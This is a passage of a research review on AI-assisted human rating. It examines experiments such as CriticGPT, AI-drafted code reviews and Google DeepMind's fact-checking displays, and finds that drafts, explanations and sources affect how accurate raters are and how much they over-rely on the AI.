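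The experiment also can't show how much anchoring CriticGPT's criticisms to quotations from the code mattered, because no group received them as general comments. The quotations may have made the criticisms easier to check, or they may have discouraged contractors from looking at the rest of the code. No group finished a critique before seeing the AI's, either.

Anchored drafts may work poorly for some bugs. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that a complex bug can be spread over many lines and be hard to locate or explain, and that they did not study such bugs. Suppose one part of a program records prices in pounds and another part, 200 lines away, reads them as pence. Either part would be fine alone, so the rater faces the same difficulty as with the two contradictory sentences about the length of the museum visit. The code in these tests was also short and never spanned several files,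 which made such bugs less likely.

### Whether drafts change the verdict

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT named a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the reviewer decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of answers first rated flawless by that much only 6 per cent of the time.

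The two percentages cover different sets of answers, so they do not show that the critiques made people four times as likely to spot a bad answer. The 24 per cent is a share of the answers in which CriticGPT named a problem, while the 6 per cent is a share of answers rated flawless, without that selection. Suppose CriticGPT names a problem in 250 of 1,000 answers rated flawless. People would then mark down 24 per cent of the 250, or 60 answers, the same number as in a second unaided reading of all 1,000. If CriticGPT named a problem in 500, they would mark down 120. The benefit therefore depends on how often CriticGPT names a problem, which neither percentage measures.

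Even in the first case, CriticGPT would have been useful, because people would have found the same number of bad answers while reviewing a quarter as many answers. To learn whether reading the critiques also helps, researchers would need a second group to reread the selected answers without them. This group would probably mark down more than 6 per cent of those answers, since CriticGPT is likely to have selected worse answers than average.

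The evidence is weaker when raters choose between two answers, as they do for most RLHF data. Saunders and colleagues first tried their model's critiques on this task. Critiques written by people significantly improved raters' choices, measured against the combined verdict of five other raters, but the improvement from the model's critiques was within the margin of error.

McAleese and colleagues also found no significant benefit from an early critic's comments on difficult problems from programming contests. Contractors saw comments on two solutions and had 20 minutes to decide which was correct, without running the code. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find wrong ones that could fool people, and a critic with one attempt at each usually could not find the bugs either. The cost kept them from training a model on assisted judgements. They assume that catching more bugs will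 lead to better training data, but warn that drafts could introduce consistent new biases.

### Adjusting the number of highlights

McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. They controlled this trade-off by adjusting how many passages CriticGPT quoted.

Their program starts the critique with the marker that opens a quotation, which forces CriticGPT to pick a piece of code and comment on it. It generates four versions, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces each of these to quote another passage, again in four versions. After four rounds, there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques of various lengths. The program picks the one with the highest value of

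reward model's score + m × number of highlighted passages

where m sets the bonus for each extra highlight. Suppose a critique with two highlights has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five highlights scores 0.4. If m is 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If m is 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. The four settings that the researchers tried gave averages of two, three, four and five highlights, and they normally used the one that gave four.

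For a given rate of false claims, contractors assisted by CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than CriticGPT did alone at any setting. The researchers do not know which setting leads to the best training data. To find out, they would have to collect data and train a separate model at each one, which they considered too expensive.

The right balance depends on who has to deal with the false claims. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI system that comments on programmers' proposed changes to software. They want comments for which this sum is as high as possible:

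P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment takes five minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another ten. If missing the bug would waste an hour later, the comment is worth showing when it has at least a 21 per cent chance of being correct. If missing it would waste only ten minutes, the chance has to be at least 75 per cent. Showing a comment about a minor problem can therefore waste more time than it saves on average, even when the comment is probably correct.

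Trębacz and colleagues accepted lower recall because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. For automatic checks during training, the researchers prefer to catch as many errors as possible, since no programmer has to read the false alarms. Both kinds of error matter in a rater's pre-filled form, because false comments take up the rater's time and a flaw that the draft leaves out may affect the training data.

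### Whether a draft narrows the search

The CriticGPT contractors may have added few comments because the draft left little to find, or because they stopped looking. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested this more directly in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024). They planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. Twenty-nine professional developers then carried out 72 reviews. They started 24 without a draft, 24 from a draft by GPT-4, and 24 from a draft that listed exactly the planted issues. The researchers wrote the last set of drafts themselves but told the developers they came from an AI.

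| | No draft | GPT-4's draft | Complete draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

Developers kept an average of 89 per cent of the issues in GPT-4's drafts, but found no more planted issues than they did without a draft. With the drafts, they reported additional issues, most of which two outside developers rated as minor. The drafts did not save time either, since developers had to read and check them, although the differences in time were not statistically significant.

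GPT-4's drafts included 42 per cent of the planted issues on average. If developers kept all of these and ended up with the median of 50 per cent, they found only about 14 per cent of the issues that the draft had missed (8 of the remaining 58 percentage points). This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median. The share may also be low simply because GPT-4 found the easy issues that people find anyway and left the hard ones.

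The lines developers commented on are better evidence that the drafts narrowed their search. Each review covered about as much code with a draft as without one, but reviewers who started from GPT-4's draft tended to comment on the same lines as each other. Together they covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 without a draft.

The harm would then be greatest for a developer who pools several raters' critiques. Suppose a shared draft identifies 42 per cent of the flaws, and each rater independently finds 14 per cent of the rest. One rater using the draft would catch 50 per cent of the flaws, and five would together catch 73 per cent. Five unaided raters who each independently catch half the flaws would together catch 97 per cent. That figure is too optimistic because real raters miss some of the same flaws, but a shared draft would add to the flaws they all miss.

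The experiment was too small to show that GPT-4's drafts had no effect on recall. If developers find 50 per cent of the planted issues without a draft, the uncertainty in the researchers' statistical model is consistent with their finding anywhere from about 33 to 66 per cent with one. Tufano and colleagues also cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which existing comments helped reviewers find certain types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. A draft can evidently lead reviewers to search more widely for some kinds of problem and less widely for others.

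Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has finished their own. This keeps the two searches independent, but it won't save any time, and they did not test it. Another option is to have raters choose suggestions from a list, like the one Saunders and colleagues used. Hurried raters who do nothing would then submit none of the AI's claims, rather than all of them as they would with a pre-filled form. None of these experiments compared the list with a pre-filled form.

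Reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to which design works best. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that showed an AI's review at the start and another that gave help on request. They generally preferred to see the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), teaching assistants often preferred AI-written feedback on students' proofs to writing their own, even though the AI's grading often differed from theirs. Neither result shows whether people overlooked more errors.

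A very small trial in academic peer review fits the idea that a shared draft makes people's ratings more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a paper on the basis of the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower range could easily be chance, since the trial covered one paper and each group had different people, and narrower ratings are not necessarily less accurate.

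### The rater's part when the critic is stronger

AI critics now miss fewer planted flaws than GPT-4 did in 2024, but they still miss some. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Pooling also helped in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), where the best model caught 71.6 per cent of planted errors and all the models together caught 83.3 per cent.

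A developer who wants higher recall can therefore add a second AI critic before adding a second person. Adding a person makes more sense where AI critics share a weakness. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of papers from Nature journals. The share of criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported was higher for AI reviewers than for the top-rated human reviewers. But the AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped with each other far more than the human reviewers' did. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* found that AI reviewers list concrete technical problems exhaustively, while people contribute most of the higher-level criticism.

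These results suggest giving raters the tasks that a longer AI draft does not do, such as looking for what is missing and deciding which problems matter. A pre-filled list of anchored comments is badly suited to both. Before showing the AI draft, a tool could ask the rater what a good answer must include. For the museum summary, a teacher might list the price, opening hours and booking rule, and would then notice that the booking rule was missing even if every AI critic had overlooked it.

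Raters still need to catch the critic's own mistakes. Litvak did not measure false claims, so a system could have caught many of the planted errors partly by raising many objections. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes an AI system for unsolved mathematical problems, reports both missed errors and mistaken objections. Its critic accepted a proof that human referees later rejected for relying on an unsupported claim, and repeatedly rejected another that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions. On a third problem, a critic that had followed the earlier work accepted incomplete versions of the proof seven times, while a fresh critic rejected them all. AI critics, too, may therefore do better if they have not seen someone else's draft first.

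Judging a critique can be easier than judging the answer, even for people who are worse at the task than the AI. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people who criticised an AI's answers to mathematics exam questions reached the right answer 53 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the AI's first answers. When people judged the AI's critiques of answers, their accuracy rose to 56 per cent. This three-point gain is small, and the AI, Qwen2.5-7B, was only modestly capable, so it is unclear whether the method would work with a much more capable system.

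Many programmers doubt that people will have time for careful checking. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of online discussions, quotes practitioners who say that AI has greatly increased the amount of code to review but not the number of reviewers. One predicts that human review will become "performative" unless an automated tool makes the first pass.

OpenAI's code reviewer already makes such a first pass. As of October 2025, it handled more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7 per cent of its comments. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the comments are useful, but the figure does not measure precision, because a programmer can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. They also warn that teams may rely too much on the reviewer and treat a review without comments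 as proof that the code is safe.

When the researchers measured how many bugs the AI reviewer caught, they could use only bugs that people had already identified. They acknowledge that such a test cannot show whether the reviewer's new findings are correct. This problem will grow as AI critics improve. Planting flaws in the outputs avoids part of the problem, but only for flaws that someone can think of.

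The experiment by Tufano and colleagues that gave developers complete drafts suggests how people might work with a very strong critic. Developers kept nearly everything in these drafts and took no less time than they did without one. Every comment was correct, so they were right to keep them, but the experiment could not show whether they would have noticed a false one. Researchers could test this by adding one false comment to an otherwise excellent draft and leaving out one serious flaw. They could then see whether developers still check the comments well enough to delete the false one and read the code closely enough to add the missing flaw.

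## Experiments on what an AI assistant shows the rater

An AI assistant can help raters judge an output without writing any of the critique. It can show them, for example, search results, quotations from sources, an explanation, a verdict or a confidence score. Researchers have tested which of these help, mostly on tasks where people judge whether a statement is true.

The main danger is over-reliance, in which a rater accepts the assistant's advice when it is wrong. A rater can also reject good advice, which is under-reliance. Reliance is appropriate when the rater avoids both errors.

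| | Rater follows the assistant | Rater does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Assistant is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Raters' average accuracy can hide over-reliance on the assistant. In an invented example, raters judge whether 100 sentences in AI-written museum summaries are true, and the assistant is right about 80 of them.

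| | Correct on the 80 the assistant gets right | Correct on the 20 it gets wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters alone | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| Raters with the assistant | 72 | 6 | 78 |

The raters' total rises by ten, but they catch half as many of the assistant's errors as before. They also do slightly worse than the assistant would alone, so a developer could get better verdicts without the raters.

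In this example, the assistant raises the raters' accuracy by 20 percentage points when it is right and lowers their accuracy by 30 when it is wrong, so it improves overall accuracy only if it is right more than 60 per cent of the time. The same display could raise accuracy on easy sentences but lower it on hard ones.

### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind study that measured both kinds of case. People checked 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Each sentence made at least one factual claim. Three raters trained in fact-checking had already labelled each sentence, and the study used their majority label as the correct answer.

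The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check a sentence in five steps. It split the sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations as evidence, explained what the evidence implied for each claim, and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining outputs with that verdict. For example, if 24 of 40 remaining outputs had the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 0.6.

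The researchers recruited raters from Prolific and screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. The raters could search the web themselves. In the first round, 475 people worked without the assistant. Their individual judgements were correct 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI. A majority vote among the people who judged each sentence was correct 80.6 per cent of the time (84.7 per cent in the paper's appendix).

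### Sending uncertain sentences to people

The AI was more accurate than the raters overall but less accurate on the sentences it was unsure about. Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the raters' majority vote for the other 280 sentences, so people had to review only 15 per cent of the set. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the raters 71.3 per cent. Combining the verdicts raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent, a statistically significant gain of about 30 sentences.

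The method works only if the confidence figure tracks accuracy and people's accuracy falls less than the AI's on hard items. It also leaves the AI's confident mistakes in place. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences that no person would have reviewed. The gain may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

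### Ten versions of the screen

In the second round, ten separate groups of about 72 people judged sentences on which the AI had low confidence. One group had no assistant, a second saw the AI's search results, and a third saw those results with the selected quotations. Six groups saw different combinations of explanations, verdicts and confidence figures. The last group saw a "debate", with one full output supporting "accurate" beside another supporting "inaccurate". All the assisted groups read warnings that the material could be misleading.

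Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as assisted raters being less accurate than unassisted raters on the sentences that the AI gets wrong. This is stricter than counting every wrong AI verdict that a rater accepts, since the rater might have made the same mistake alone. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
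|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with explanation and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45 per cent is a calculation from the other figures and does not appear in the paper.)

With the explanation and verdicts, raters did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. With only the search results and quotations, they did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. The AI's evidence may have been useful even when its conclusion was wrong. For instance, a quotation can contain the correct ticket price even if the AI misreads it.

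Neither search results alone nor the debate made a clear difference. Raters may have ignored them. The debate display was twice as long as any other, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides.

Raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence figure also did worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong, even though the tool would have labelled its confidence "low" on all 280 sentences. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 per cent of their judgements right. Those who saw the explanation and verdicts still did much worse on the AI's errors than unassisted raters with the same offer.

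The evidence that explanations and verdicts together cause over-reliance is strong (p < 0.001). The evidence that quotations improve overall accuracy is weaker (p = 0.023). The researchers compared nine displays with the unassisted group, so even if no display had any effect, at least one would produce a p-value that low up to about a fifth of the time. Quotations did significantly better than only two of the other eight displays.

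### The effect of practice

Jain and colleagues then collected more judgements with the quotations display to take majority votes, this time allowing earlier participants to return. On the 280 sentences, individuals were right 75.1 per cent of the time and the majority 84.5 per cent. Using these votes for the uncertain sentences raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent using the unassisted votes from the first round.

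The researchers acknowledge that practice may account for much of this two-point gain. In a later round, when the pool of raters had more experience, unassisted individuals scored 74.1 per cent on the 280 sentences, almost as high as the earlier group with quotations. Using their majority votes gave 90.3 per cent on the full set, and giving raters the quotations raised this only to 90.5 per cent.

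In the same round, raters who saw everything, including the confidence figure, scored 70.0 per cent on the 280 sentences, which was worse than unassisted raters. The same display had been roughly neutral for beginners. It may harm practised raters because they need the AI's help less often and have more correct judgements for it to overturn. A developer who chooses a display after one short trial should therefore test it again a few months later.

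### Explanations and links to sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar difference between explanations and sources. They asked 308 US adults hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. In a pilot, fewer than half of the participants had answered any given question correctly.

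With each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Its answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. Each person answered eight questions, one for each combination of correctness and format. The table shows how often participants gave the correct answer.

| What came with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
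|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the links undid most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

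As in the museum example, average accuracy can be higher with the display that leads to more over-reliance. If Theta were right 90 per cent of the time and these percentages stayed the same, people's accuracy would average about 72 per cent with explanations and 69 per cent with links, even though they would catch nearly twice as many of Theta's errors with links.

People opened a link in only about a quarter of the tasks that had them. The researchers had checked that the links led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate. An assistant that finds poor sources might protect raters less, or even mislead them.

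Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions that could reveal the error. In the Brazil question, the wrong answer was "yes", but the explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under half. People relied less on the wrong answers with contradictory explanations. Kim and colleagues did not introduce the contradictions deliberately, and they occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions might explain the difference. Still, a tool that highlights contradictions in an AI's explanation seems worth testing.

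### When everyone can read the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave all 208 participants, also from Prolific, access to the evidence and varied the explanation. Participants assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw an AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third instead saw a sentence that only restated the verdict and percentage.

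Participants used the AI's prediction 73.4 per cent of the time when it was right and 35.7 per cent when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference. But people in the two groups with real explanations read less of the evidence. In those groups, 55 and 57 per cent opened every document, compared with 83 per cent of those without an explanation.

People used the prediction 62.6 per cent of the time when the AI's stated certainty was above 50 per cent, and 46.5 per cent of the time when it was below, although the researchers had chosen claims so that the AI was right equally often at both levels. Statistics in the documents, which had no named sources, also swayed participants. Some took numbers as a sign that a document was credible.

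Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence may prevent explanations from causing over-reliance. DeepMind's results cast doubt on this, because its raters over-relied on explanations and verdicts even with the quotations on the same screen. However, DeepMind compared raters who saw a verdict and explanation with raters who saw neither, while all of Warren's participants saw a verdict, so her study could only test what an explanation adds to a verdict. It also could not measure the effect of the evidence, because every group had it.

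The tasks also differed. Warren's participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. The researchers had first planned to ask whether each claim was true or false, but people in a pilot often read the evidence and ignored the AI. Doing more research was a safe choice. DeepMind's raters could skip a sentence or say they could not assess it, but they had been asked to avoid both. This difference may have made it easier for Warren's participants to resist a wrong verdict.

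DeepMind's study and Kim's agree more closely. In both, people caught more of the AI's errors when they had sources but no explanation than when they had both. But DeepMind's study displayed quotations on the screen without a verdict, while Kim's gave an answer with links that people had to click to open. Neither study establishes whether showing the sources matters more than hiding the AI's conclusion. All three studies recruited crowd workers, so the results may not apply to specialists, who have more knowledge to check the AI against.

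### An earlier success reconsidered

Raters may also do well with an assistant without checking what it says. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, raise this possibility about an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022). In that experiment, people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model alone. Bowman's team suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

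Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that longer discussions were associated with wrong answers on questions of factual knowledge. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication by Bowman's team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia's team found no such pattern on reading-comprehension questions.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that some participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model's. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone. Suppose the model is right 75 per cent of the time on every kind of question, and a person knows the answers to a fifth of the questions. If the person answers those and copies the model on the rest, their accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80 per cent, without checking any of the model's answers. The advantage over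 the model disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

The reanalysis weakens the case that cross-examination caused the success, but it does not prove that people used this strategy. They may have asked more about harder questions, which they were also more likely to get wrong.

### Two tests with unfamiliar questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would know the answers. In both, participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on three-quarters of the questions.

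In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after chatting with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent but stayed below the model's 75 per cent. Half had first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the other half on questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it needs a separate test.

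In 72 cases, a participant answered correctly even though the model had given the wrong answer when the researchers asked it directly. In 20 of them, the model gave the participant the right answer during the chat. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had answered wrongly, so skilful questioning led to the right answer about a fifth of the time. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is wrong but consistent.

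The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They first estimated the probability of each answer, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of questions to investigate that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it. Among the first 67 participants, the list lowered accuracy slightly, from 74 to 72 per cent. This effect disappeared among the other 39, whom the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer and allowed to stop once they felt sure. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of GPT-4's questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so a better list might have helped.

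### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

After their online research, participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened among participants paid for correct answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. They suggest that people grew more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

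Confirming a minor claim should usually make a rater only slightly more confident in an answer. Suppose a rater is 75 per cent sure that an AI's answer is right, then confirms one of its background facts. If such facts are true in 95 per cent of right answers and 85 per cent of wrong ones, the rater should be only 77 per cent sure after the check. A rater who checks the five easiest claims in a wrong answer and finds them all true may feel much surer than that.

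Reading the AI's answer first may be only part of the explanation. Some questions could be misleading enough to lead anyone who researches them online towards the wrong answer. To test this, researchers could randomly assign some people to research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer, then compare how confident the two groups become in each wrong answer.

Recchia and colleagues recruited ten people to work without AI, but did not assign them randomly. They averaged 73 per cent accuracy, about the same as the main groups, but their scores varied much more. The best two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while the worst two scored 50 and 58 per cent. Ten people are too few to show that the AI lowered the strongest researchers' accuracy, but the possibility deserves a larger test, since average scores would hide such an effect.

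*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the paper, says that its null results apply only to the simple methods and settings tested and reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight more broadly. The longer 2025 version adds that every question had only two possible answers, that participants' motivation may have varied, and that GPT-4's research questions were often poor.

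### From verdicts to written critiques

None of these experiments measured the quality of written critiques. DeepMind's raters judged one sentence at a time, so they did not have to find the flawed sentence in a long answer. They also had no way to report an omission and were not asked to explain their verdicts.

Even so, the results are a reason to be careful with pre-filled critiques. A drafted comment that gives both a verdict and an explanation resembles the displays that caused the most over-reliance at DeepMind. A tool could instead show the line "entry costs £6 per pupil" from the museum's notice beside the answer's "£9" and leave the rater to write the comment. Having to work out what the difference means might lead the rater to make fewer false claims, though it would take longer than accepting a draft.

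Quotations chosen to check an answer's claims will not show what the answer leaves out. To help raters find omissions, the assistant would have to start from the source and show lines that the answer doesn't cover. For the museum summary, one such line would be the rule about booking two weeks ahead. A claim-by-claim display could include these lines in the same list as the answer's claims.

Explanations could also mislead people who read a finished critique. Kim's participants rated how well Theta had justified its answers, and answers with an explanation but no links averaged 5.5 out of 7 whether they were right or wrong. When Theta was wrong and gave no links, 28 per cent of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave an explanation, compared with 65 per cent if it didn't. So a second rater may be a poor check on a well-written but mistaken critique unless the tool also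 shows the evidence.

Showing raters the same evidence may reduce the variety in their responses less than showing them the same draft. In the DeepMind study, everyone in the quotations group saw the same AI-selected material for a given sentence, yet a majority vote was nine points more accurate than individual judgements. The raters' mistakes must have differed enough for voting to correct many of them. It is unclear whether their written criticisms would have differed as much, because people can reach different verdicts from the same few facts.

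Routing by confidence could work for critiques too. A developer could have an AI criticise the same answer 50 times and count how often each flaw comes up. The tool would accept flaws that appear in nearly every critique and send a person those that appear in, say, a third. But no one would review a flaw that the AI never mentions, just as no one would have seen the 125 or so confident errors in DeepMind's set. The developer would still need people to read a random sample of answers in full, without the AI's list, to estimate how many flaws the AI misses.
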